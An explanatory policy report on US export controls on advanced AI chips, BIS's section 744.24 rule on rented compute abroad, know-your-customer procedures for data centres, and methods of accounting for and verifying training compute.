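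On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia did not say whether the halt was permanent. By then the American licence was no longer the main obstacle. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused to accept H200s (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

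### Licences for five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this by "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries. Chips already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The document also created the new controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Under these controls, a seller must warn its buyer that a later change of use may need the bureau's permission.

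Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that the exemption covers the big American cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore receive H100s in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian compute provider there had to apply for one.

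The monthly reports could give BIS a regular account, which it has lacked, of the chips that American companies receive in the five countries. But exporters write the reports, and they may not know if a buyer later moves, leases or sells a chip. The exemption also shares the weaknesses of the headquarters tests. A company run from California may count as American even if its money and most of its customers come from China, although the new data-centre controls may still apply to it.

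Singapore illustrates the limits of licensing by destination. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of its chips were in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. If a Singaporean firm has chips delivered to Johor, the seller needs a licence because they are going to Malaysia, but the requirement for Singapore may not cover the sale if the firm has them delivered to a country where no licence is needed. Smugglers can also change routes faster than the Commerce Department can extend the licence requirement to more countries.

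BIS has treated the United Arab Emirates more favourably since a July 2026 rule. Sales there also need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve applications, and sales involving only certain preapproved companies are exempt, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and A&O Shearman.

The five-country requirement is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licence requirement that BIS never enforced. The Biden administration issued that rule in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers, with exceptions for buyers that BIS considered low-risk, and would have restricted exports of the weights of some AI models. Industry and US allies protested, and the Trump administration abandoned it. When BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced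 chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. It ended the scheme for Data Center Validated End Users, and presumably with it those data centres' duty to keep inventory logs.

### Rules that depend on where a chip comes from

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and have TSMC make them, using a front company to place the order. BIS issued the foundry rule in January 2025 to prevent this.

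A foundry may not know how powerful a chip will be. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, which may not make the performance clear anyway. Another company may later package the chip into a product that exceeds the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to tell foundries to be suspicious of any product with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled level, so a dishonest designer could stay just below 50 billion and lie about the rest.

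The foundry rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip, the kind that does calculations, is a controlled AI chip. It then needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption. As BIS first wrote the rule, there were three ways to do so:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer.
- A packager that BIS has approved verifies the chip's technical details.
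- The designer counts as "authorised". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in a listed country, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

BIS also based the checks on facts that the companies can verify themselves. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the packager. The weak point is the designer's identity, because a front company in a friendly country could still claim to be the designer of a chip meant for somebody else. Designers must supply information that makes this harder but not impossible.

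In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, based on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Israel is outside the group of countries whose designers can be authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any Israeli designer of advanced chips that BIS has not already approved. BIS provided the exceptions because, as it acknowledged in 2025, the presumption could catch a substantial number of low-risk sales. Removing exceptions makes it harder for front companies to evade the rules, but it also delays more honest designers.

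The United States has also tried to discourage the use of chips that Chinese companies design. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach US export controls, because it considered the chips likely to have been made in violation of US limits on what Huawei can have made with American technology. The warning added no new licence requirement, but explained an existing rule that forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that it is the product of a violation. A Malaysian data centre that installed Ascend chips could therefore be at risk even if it bought them openly from Huawei. The warning is likely to deter companies that need American suppliers or banks, but BIS can do little about a data centre in Shenzhen that needs neither.

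China, in turn, restricts US chips. Financial Express reports that as of November 2026, Beijing was limiting imports of H200s to encourage its technology companies to use domestic processors. Officials had allowed some purchases but withheld approval for large-scale imports, so a Chinese company needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments. China allowed the first sales some months after BIS approved them. In November, its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures against the new US rules.

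### Rivals, substitutes and allies

Supporters of strict conditions argue that limiting China's supply of compute slows its AI developers. The licensing records partly support this. Sellers asked to export nearly four chips for every one that BIS approved, and Alibaba received approval for fewer than one in twelve of the chips it wanted. Chinese companies that could not buy enough chips had to rent them abroad or buy them from smugglers, which probably cost more and was less secure.

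The 3.4 million figure may overstate the shortage because buyers who expect their orders to be cut have a reason to ask for more than they need. The records also don't show how much of the shortage comes from American limits and how much from Chinese ones. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong, Chinese developers would have had much more compute in 2026 under the same US rules.

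Huang has argued that the controls help China's chipmakers. Protecting them from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position", he said on an earnings call, according to The Korea Times. He says Chinese companies that can buy American chips will depend on American technology, while bans force Chinese rivals to innovate. He profits from the sales, but his argument can be tested against what happened when BIS relaxed the rules.

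Chinese companies tried to buy the H200, but their government held them back, so American permission alone was not enough to regain the market. Huang could reply that Beijing would have welcomed American chips without US controls, but learned from years of bans not to depend on them. This is plausible, but it would also mean that looser licensing now would recover few sales. China was already supporting its chip industry before the first US controls in October 2022, so it probably would have sought substitutes anyway, perhaps with less urgency.

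The January rule attempted a compromise. Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". China would get enough chips to keep its developers using Nvidia's products, but the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, Vera Rubin. To accept these terms, Beijing would have to let its companies depend on older foreign chips while a foreign regulator asked for lists of their customers. It would have had good reasons to refuse even if it had no domestic chipmakers to protect.

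The harm to US partners is easier to see. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister told operators to comply with the November rules but did not know how they would affect companies' financing. Lenders will probably hesitate to finance a data centre whose chips may not arrive. Wong thought Singapore could manage the loss of transit trade and was more concerned about getting chips for local companies and data centres. The United States has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, although Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

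Nvidia may lose much less. Kress said the November rules, including those on data centres, would not affect its total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips, although the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could reduce its data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If Kress is right, a provider in Johor that loses its place in the queue will suffer a loss that Nvidia avoids, while the provider's American competitors keep receiving chips without a licence.

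BIS could reduce that burden by deciding applications quickly, but Business Today reports that applications piled up after Trump agreed to the H200 sales. BIS had expected the January rule to add only about 100 applications a year, and it now has to review sales to five more countries.

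## Conditions on renting compute

Until November 2026, US export law appeared to let a provider in Johor decide who could rent its H100s. A Shenzhen company that needed a licence to buy a single H100 could rent thousands in Malaysia, train a model on them and download the finished weights to China. BIS is trying to stop this with section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, in force since 19 November 2026. Dille (2026) described the section as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

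### Why renting escaped the controls on shipment

Export controls traditionally apply when something moves or changes hands, but a rented chip stays in its rack and keeps the same owner. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners use software on its US server as long as they could not download the code.

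BIS's October 2023 chip rule required a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there met demand that Chinese companies could no longer satisfy at home. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but companies had less reason to smuggle chips when they could rent them, apparently legally.

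In May 2025 BIS warned chip sellers that they might need a licence if they knew a provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental still seemed lawful.

### What section 744.24 covers

A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Those customers are companies that are headquartered in a listed country or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The rule also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology. BIS decides applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

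The licence requirement in section 744.24 applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including American-owned ones, as WilmerHale points out. Microsoft can receive H100s in Johor without the new licence for Malaysia, but it would need a licence under section 744.24 to serve a large Chinese customer there.

Companies cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. A foreign-made product normally falls outside US export law if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this allowance when they know covered chips will serve a restricted data centre.

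The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering a licence requirement that would apply in Johor. BIS may have concentrated on foreign sites because US officials can demand records much more easily from a company in Virginia, but the computing is equally useful to the customer in either place.

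BIS says it is concerned that customers could use rented compute to train or run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Its rule calls these "super intelligence" models, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the technical definition of a controlled chip has not changed.

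### Counting to 12 million

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are just enough to exceed the threshold. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Nvidia also sells the B200 in racks of 72, and five racks are enough. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

Section 744.24 counts only the compute that companies from listed countries can use, and adds together what they receive at one data centre or across "linked data centers". The examples below assume that every Chinese customer has its headquarters in China.

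| Arrangement | TPP available to Chinese customers | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one unlinked site | 7.9 million | No |
| It rents 500 at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| It rents 500 at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million at each | No |
| A Chinese company rents 500 and a Malaysian bank rents 500, at one site | 7.9 million | No |
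| 95 Chinese companies rent eight H100s each, at one site | 12.03 million | Yes, if BIS adds customers together |

The last answer depends on how one reads the text, which refers to access for "companies" in the plural. WilmerHale also describes the count as covering access by companies within the rule's scope. On this reading, a provider that checked only its biggest customers could cross the threshold by renting out one server at a time.

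Two sites are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A digital link is enough, without a dedicated cable. Large cloud companies design their sites to work together this way, so they will probably have to add up their Chinese customers' compute across many data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves customers from listed countries. That could keep a site's count down, but the operator could no longer use those chips for other customers when they were idle.

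Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents. A company renting 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while one renting 800 for a day appears to exceed it, even though the first gets about 320 times as much computation. BIS may have chosen this measure because a provider can calculate it before signing a contract, but total computation better indicates how large a model a customer could train.

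The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies it to a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. If a Singaporean start-up rents 800 H100s in Johor to adapt a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen, the compute provider may need a licence even though the carmaker never logs in to the provider's system.

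A harder case is a European developer that runs a chat model in Johor for customers worldwide, including a few Chinese companies. A literal reading of "providing" models would include this service. It is hard to say how much of the developer's compute would count towards the 12 million, because the same chips serve all its customers.

### Knowledge, and changes after the sale

A seller needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use when it makes the sale. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

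To show that it did not know of a restricted use, the seller has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must establish whether people or companies in listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers should keep records of all this.

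The ownership check is broader than the licence test. It would identify a businessman in Shenzhen who directly owns a Singaporean company, whereas the headquarters tests can miss him. The operative text mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats companies that such individuals own or control as covered by the licence requirement too, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be broadening "ultimate parent" to include control. A cautious provider would include these customers in its count until BIS clarifies this.

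Responsibility can pass to the provider after delivery. Suppose the Johor provider gets a licence to import 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and, six months later, wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or the data centre operator, needs a licence first, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The seller has not broken section 744.24 if it did not know of the plan and warned the buyer that such a change would need permission.

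BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a licence for a particular data centre or destination, after which the company can no longer claim that it did not know.

### The exception for recommender systems

Companies do not need a licence for compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system", which BIS defines as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The party relying on the exception must report the arrangement to BIS.

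A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to choose which shoes to show each visitor. It would lose the exception if it also used the chips to write descriptions of the shoes, because BIS excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

BIS reasons that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But an H100 rented to run a recommender system can also train a language model, and the provider may not notice unless it monitors the work. Even legitimate use of the exception helps Chinese AI developers indirectly, because a company that moves its recommender system to rented chips in Singapore can use its own chips in China for other work. The exception probably makes sense as a way to spare ordinary trade, but it weakens the limits on China's total compute more than its narrow definition suggests.

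### Existing services and BIS's reading of the 2023 rule

A data centre that was already providing a "significant" amount of compute to companies from listed countries must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or it will "face future export restrictions". A&O Shearman points out that BIS has not defined "significant" for this purpose, although 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess.

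The text requires providers to obtain a licence by the deadline, so applying by then is not enough. Because BIS already had a backlog, a provider that applied in November could reach February without an answer and have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its future supply of chips. Providers that want to continue also have to tell BIS about customers it may object to.

Some data centres below the threshold may need a licence anyway. In the preamble to the rule, BIS states that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from a listed country has always applied when that entity was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of a data centre's computing capacity. The new test uses an amount of compute instead of a share. A Chinese company that rents 500 of the 900 H100s at an unlinked site is therefore below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, but it exceeds the 50 per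 cent limit because it has 56 per cent of the capacity.

BIS advises anyone who has breached the 2023 control to make a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared lawful. Many companies in South-east Asia built data centres for Chinese tenants believing the business was lawful, and their suppliers now have to decide whether to report sales they considered legal. A disclosure would normally count in a company's favour if BIS imposed a penalty, but it would also give BIS evidence for a legal theory the company might want to challenge.

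### A provider's KYC procedure

A January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register already required Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to have "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. Section 744.24 extends similar duties to data centres in every other country and leaves providers to work out most of the details.

Suppose Merlion, a fictional start-up in Singapore, asks to rent 800 H100s from the Johor provider for six months. The following procedure might give the provider and its chip supplier what they need.

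1. **Identify the customer.** The provider takes Merlion's registration documents, its address, its directors' names and its payment details, and checks them against the Entity List and other US lists.
2. **Trace its owners.** Merlion's founder lives in Singapore and owns 60 per cent of the shares. An investment fund in Hangzhou owns the rest. The provider asks for the shareholders' agreement, in case the fund can appoint most of the directors or block major decisions.
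3. **Ask what the compute is for, and for whom.** Merlion says it will train a translation model for its own app. The provider asks whether it will train models for other companies, supply them to customers in listed countries or sublet the chips.
4. **Update the count.** If the fund controls Merlion, its 800 H100s bring 12.7 million TPP into the provider's total, which is enough to exceed the threshold alone.
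5. **Decide, and write the conditions into the contract.** The provider can accept Merlion, offer it fewer chips, apply for a licence or refuse. The contract can forbid subletting without consent, require notice of any change in ownership and let the provider suspend the service while it investigates.
6. **Monitor the account.** The provider repeats the ownership check every few months and compares Merlion's metered usage with its stated purpose.
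7. **Act on what it finds.** If Merlion turns out to be training a model for the fund, the provider suspends the work, keeps the records and takes advice on whether to report itself to BIS.

The provider has to use judgement about Merlion because of the fund in Hangzhou. The fund's 40 per cent stake does not make it a parent, and many Singaporean start-ups have Chinese investors who have no say in daily business. The provider should base its decision on the shareholders' agreement, not on the nationality of the investors or staff. BIS bases its rules on where people and companies are located, so a Chinese citizen living in Singapore is not covered merely because of her passport. Screening by surname or nationality will turn away legitimate customers and may break discrimination law.

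Under the supplier's refusal test, a customer that will not name its owners is a clear red flag, because the provider will have nothing to show the supplier. Other red flags follow from BIS's general guidance to exporters, which lists customers who are reluctant to explain how they will use a product or whose order does not fit their business.

| What the provider notices | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
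|---|---|---|
| The customer will not identify its owners | Investors want privacy | Confirmation from an independent auditor, or refuse |
| A company with no staff wants hundreds of chips | A well-funded firm has just started | Evidence of funding, and a visit |
| An unrelated company pays the bill | A parent or investor pays for the group | Proof of the relationship |
| Several accounts have the same administrator | A contractor manages them | The owners of each account, and a combined count |
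| The customer resells compute | Reselling is a normal business | The reseller's own KYC records |
| A customer orders exactly 757 H100s | It wants to stay within the law | Any other accounts, and any plans to link them |
| Log-ins come mainly from China | Staff travel or work there | The names and employers of the users |

Megaspeed, with its newly formed shareholder and outside money, would have matched several of these descriptions. But each of those facts can have an ordinary explanation, and a provider with thousands of customers cannot investigate every new company that borrows heavily. It can reasonably check small accounts automatically and save detailed questions for large orders, as long as it records where every customer's parent company is based. Without that record, it cannot add up the 95 small accounts in the earlier example.

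Providers are least able to check what a customer does on behalf of someone else. The Johor provider's metering records may show that Merlion is running a large training job, but not whose data it is using or who will receive the model. A careful procedure cannot stop Merlion from lying about this, but it makes it harder to do so without leaving evidence.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

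In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting servers in the United States to attack American targets, and investigators often could not identify them. Cloud companies would have had to collect details such as names, addresses, payment information and IP addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

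| | 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check customers | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Data centres outside the United States, at their suppliers' request |
| Which customers matter | Foreign customers from any country | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in listed countries |
| Amount of compute | Any, for identity checks | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
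| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Not covered |
| Main result | The provider knows and records the customer's identity | Somebody needs a licence |

The proposal would have covered the Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia, but would not by itself have stopped the rental. Section 744.24 covers a case the proposal would have missed, a Malaysian-owned provider that does not sell any American company's services. The two would work better together, because the effectiveness of a licence requirement depends on how well the provider knows its customers.

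Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule a year later. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement to report AI training. He left in place the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021, so the government could revive those checks without a new law.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive H100s at a subsidiary in Singapore, and renting the same chips from another company there gives it much the same computing power. US law also lets BIS regulate a change of use within a foreign country, and BIS has long restricted ordinary goods bound for missile or nuclear programmes. On this view, BIS is licensing a use of the chip and does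 not need to regulate the provider's service.

The opposing argument starts from BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014. A provider still sends the user no goods, software or technology, and when the Johor provider gives the Hangzhou company a login, the chips' owner, holder and location do not change. If taking on a new customer counts as transferring the hardware, the same logic would seem to cover other kinds of cloud computing. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its earlier position considerably but has not abandoned it.

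BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law as of 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. Any bill that Congress has not passed before its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

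WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since to avoid being sued an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. The government also seems to have disagreed internally about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which is unusual for an agency to announce about its own regulation.

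BIS's legal case for putting conditions on compute rental looks strong for new chip sales. It can refuse to license chips for a Malaysian data centre because of what the data centre plans to do with them, just as it refuses to license goods for a missile factory. Its case is weaker for chips that providers imported lawfully and already rent out. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition a licence under the 90-day provision would lift.

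A court may take a long time to settle the matter. The statute behind the export controls exempts BIS from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal regulations, so a provider might have to wait for a penalty and then argue that BIS had no power to impose it. Few will want to try, because BIS can refuse future licences or add a provider to the Entity List. A provider that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips can therefore lose its supply even if it is right about the law. This threat matters much less to a provider that is closing down or switching to Chinese chips.

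### Effects on providers and their customers

Johor's data centres have the most at stake because Chinese technology companies lease most of their capacity. Providers there can apply for licences, look for other tenants or limit how much compute each Chinese customer rents. A provider with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites cannot exceed the threshold however many Chinese customers it has, although it can still fall under the 50 per cent test. Its suppliers will still ask about its customers, so it will need some kind of know-your-customer procedure.

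Customers will have less privacy, because information about who owns them can pass from the provider to the company selling the chips, and from there to BIS. That seller may also supply the provider's competitors, and sharing the information could breach the provider's confidentiality agreements. European customers may object to a foreign government receiving personal details about their shareholders. Providers could reduce the problem by telling sellers whether any customers have owners in listed countries without naming the other customers, or by having an independent auditor confirm the result. Either approach seems to give BIS what it asks for, which is mainly whether such owners exist. BIS could make relying on an auditor safer by confirming that it will accept the auditor's statement.

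Small buyers risk being turned away. A start-up renting eight chips is not itself a concern under section 744.24, but if it has a Chinese parent, it uses up part of the provider's allowance. A provider close to the threshold can stay below it by refusing small Chinese customers, or pay lawyers to apply for a licence, and most will probably refuse the customers. Small customers from elsewhere will mainly notice longer forms and slower sign-ups, though those with complicated but innocent ownership may find that no provider wants to spend an hour on an eight-chip order.

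### Effects on Chinese access to compute

ChinaTalk's estimate of how much compute China rented abroad suggests that the rule could matter more than any location check. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how easily Chinese companies can stay below the threshold.

The simplest way to stay below the licensing threshold is to rent from several providers. A company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,570 in total, and on the wording of the rule none of the ten would need a licence under section 744.24. Splitting the chips would hurt training but have very little effect on inference. A developer that joined the ten sites over a network might turn them into linked data centres, but the providers would not necessarily know.

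This suggests that the rule will hinder the training of the largest models more than the everyday use of existing ones. BIS could close the gap by counting a customer's rentals across all providers, but that would require providers to share customer lists or report them to a central database. Regulators would then have their first reliable record of who rents large amounts of compute, but a breach of the database would expose the same information.

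Chinese companies still have other options, including data centres in the United States, Chinese chips and smuggling. Some will also be tempted to set up front companies with Singaporean owners, which the KYC checks should make harder but not impossible. Greenberg Traurig describes the rule as controlling the use of chips already abroad as well as exports. BIS has far more experience of controlling exports than of controlling use abroad, and it will depend on foreign providers to notice most violations.

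### Early reactions and rules elsewhere

BIS issued section 744.24 as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Law firms wrote much of the early published analysis, and they naturally stress the costs and legal doubts because they advise the companies that have to comply. Morrison Foerster recommends that industry focus its comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres, which are also the details BIS could change most easily without giving up the rule.

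Malaysia's planned disclosure law is probably the closest measure to the American rule outside the United States, but the government has announced no limit on whom data centres may serve. Chinese law requires many online services to verify their users' real identities, which helps the police find a user but does not restrict access to compute based on where a customer's parent company is located. A foreign government that copied the American rule would also lack the means to enforce it, because no other country can cut off a provider's supply of Nvidia chips. Singapore or Malaysia could instead make KYC checks a condition of a data centre's operating permit. Their own inspectors could then examine the records, and providers would not have to send their customers' details to a chip seller abroad.

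## Accounting for how compute was used

BIS's limit on rented compute depends on the speed of a customer's chips, so it doesn't show how the customer used them. A regulator may want to know what particular chips were used for between, say, March and June, or which chips were used to produce a finished model. Compute providers' ordinary records answer much of the first question, but hardly anybody keeps records that answer the second.

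### Counting operations

Total computation has legal weight in the European Union, because the AI Act gives some developers extra duties according to how much they used in training. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explain how to estimate it by counting arithmetic operations:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the average speed the chips achieve as a share of their theoretical peak. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

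Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100's peak is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

1,000 × 7,776,000 × 990 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This run comes to about 31 per cent of that. The developer would reach the threshold by running the same chips for 292 days, or about 3,250 chips for 90 days.

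A company can therefore exceed the American threshold without reaching the European one, or the reverse. A Chinese company that rented these 1,000 H100s in Johor would exceed BIS's limit on the first day, though its model would fall well short of the EU's threshold. One that rented only 757 H100s, just within BIS's limit, could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 386 days.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates it at 20 to 60 per cent for large models, so the total in the example could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, provided the developer documents its assumptions. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the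 true figure is above 10²⁵.

The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of bit length, whereas TPP adjusts for bit length. If the developer trained at 8 bits with the same chips, time and utilisation, it would do about twice as many operations and have to report about 6 × 10²⁴.

Developers of large language models can also check the result by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on) and then by six. A model with 50 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the hardware figure. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when developers report honestly, and suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of misreporting. This test will catch careless developers but not those who invent a consistent set of numbers.

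The Commission's total also leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. It does count the work of generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer threw away. Erben and colleagues would have left that out too, since the same data can train many models. The Commission's choice seems better for accountability, because it stops developers from moving work out of the total by relabelling it as data preparation. But it also requires developers to keep records of jobs that ran long before training began. And because the total excludes the parent's training, a model with a small total may still owe most of its ability to a parent trained on far more compute.

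### Provisioning audits

A regulator may want a figure from somebody other than the developer. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which compute providers report how much computation they supplied to each customer. The provider would do the following:

1. Collect the logs showing which chips it allocated to each customer, along with bills and any readings of utilisation or power.
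2. Apply the formula to each job. If it did not measure utilisation, it would assume a standard rate or infer one from power use.
3. Add up each customer's jobs and check the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Send the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

"Audit" is a slightly generous term for this arrangement, since the company that supplied the compute also does the counting. It becomes an audit only when BIS or the auditor compares the report with the original logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "novel" and of "medium" effectiveness. A provider has less room to lie than its customer, because its bills have to match its accounts. That safeguard mostly disappears when the same company runs the data centre and trains the model.

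Even accurate bills give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, because a customer that used half its chip-hours to answer users' questions would get much the same bill as one that used them all for training.

Reports from individual providers also understate the compute used by customers that have several providers. Suppose a developer splits 3,250 H100s evenly among five providers for 90 days. Each provider reports about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold, and only someone who adds up all five reports can see that the customer reached 10²⁵. That person also has to know that five differently named customers belong to the same group, which depends on the providers' KYC checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as American banks do to detect fraud.

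Splitting a training run across sites slows it down, but regulators cannot count on the delay to deter developers. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although those models are small compared with the leading ones.

European regulators also face the problem that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers to confirm the figures. This would add little burden, and a provider's signed confirmation is much better evidence than the developer's own spreadsheet.

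### Telling training from other work

Providers can also monitor chips' power use, network traffic and memory traffic, which follow characteristic patterns during training. Ansari cites classifiers that used these patterns to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil that fits around a GPU's supply cable to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. He then built a detector from only the recordings of permitted work (idling and inference), so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies.

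The initial recording is the weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work, the detector learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising false alarms that might reveal the problem. An inspector would have to control what ran during that recording. A day's data from a laboratory is also limited evidence of how the detector would perform in a data centre with thousands of chips.

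Another approach is to account for every hour of chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' activity and lets a verifier rerun some of the declared jobs. The operator then argues that the remaining hours are too few to hide a forbidden training run.

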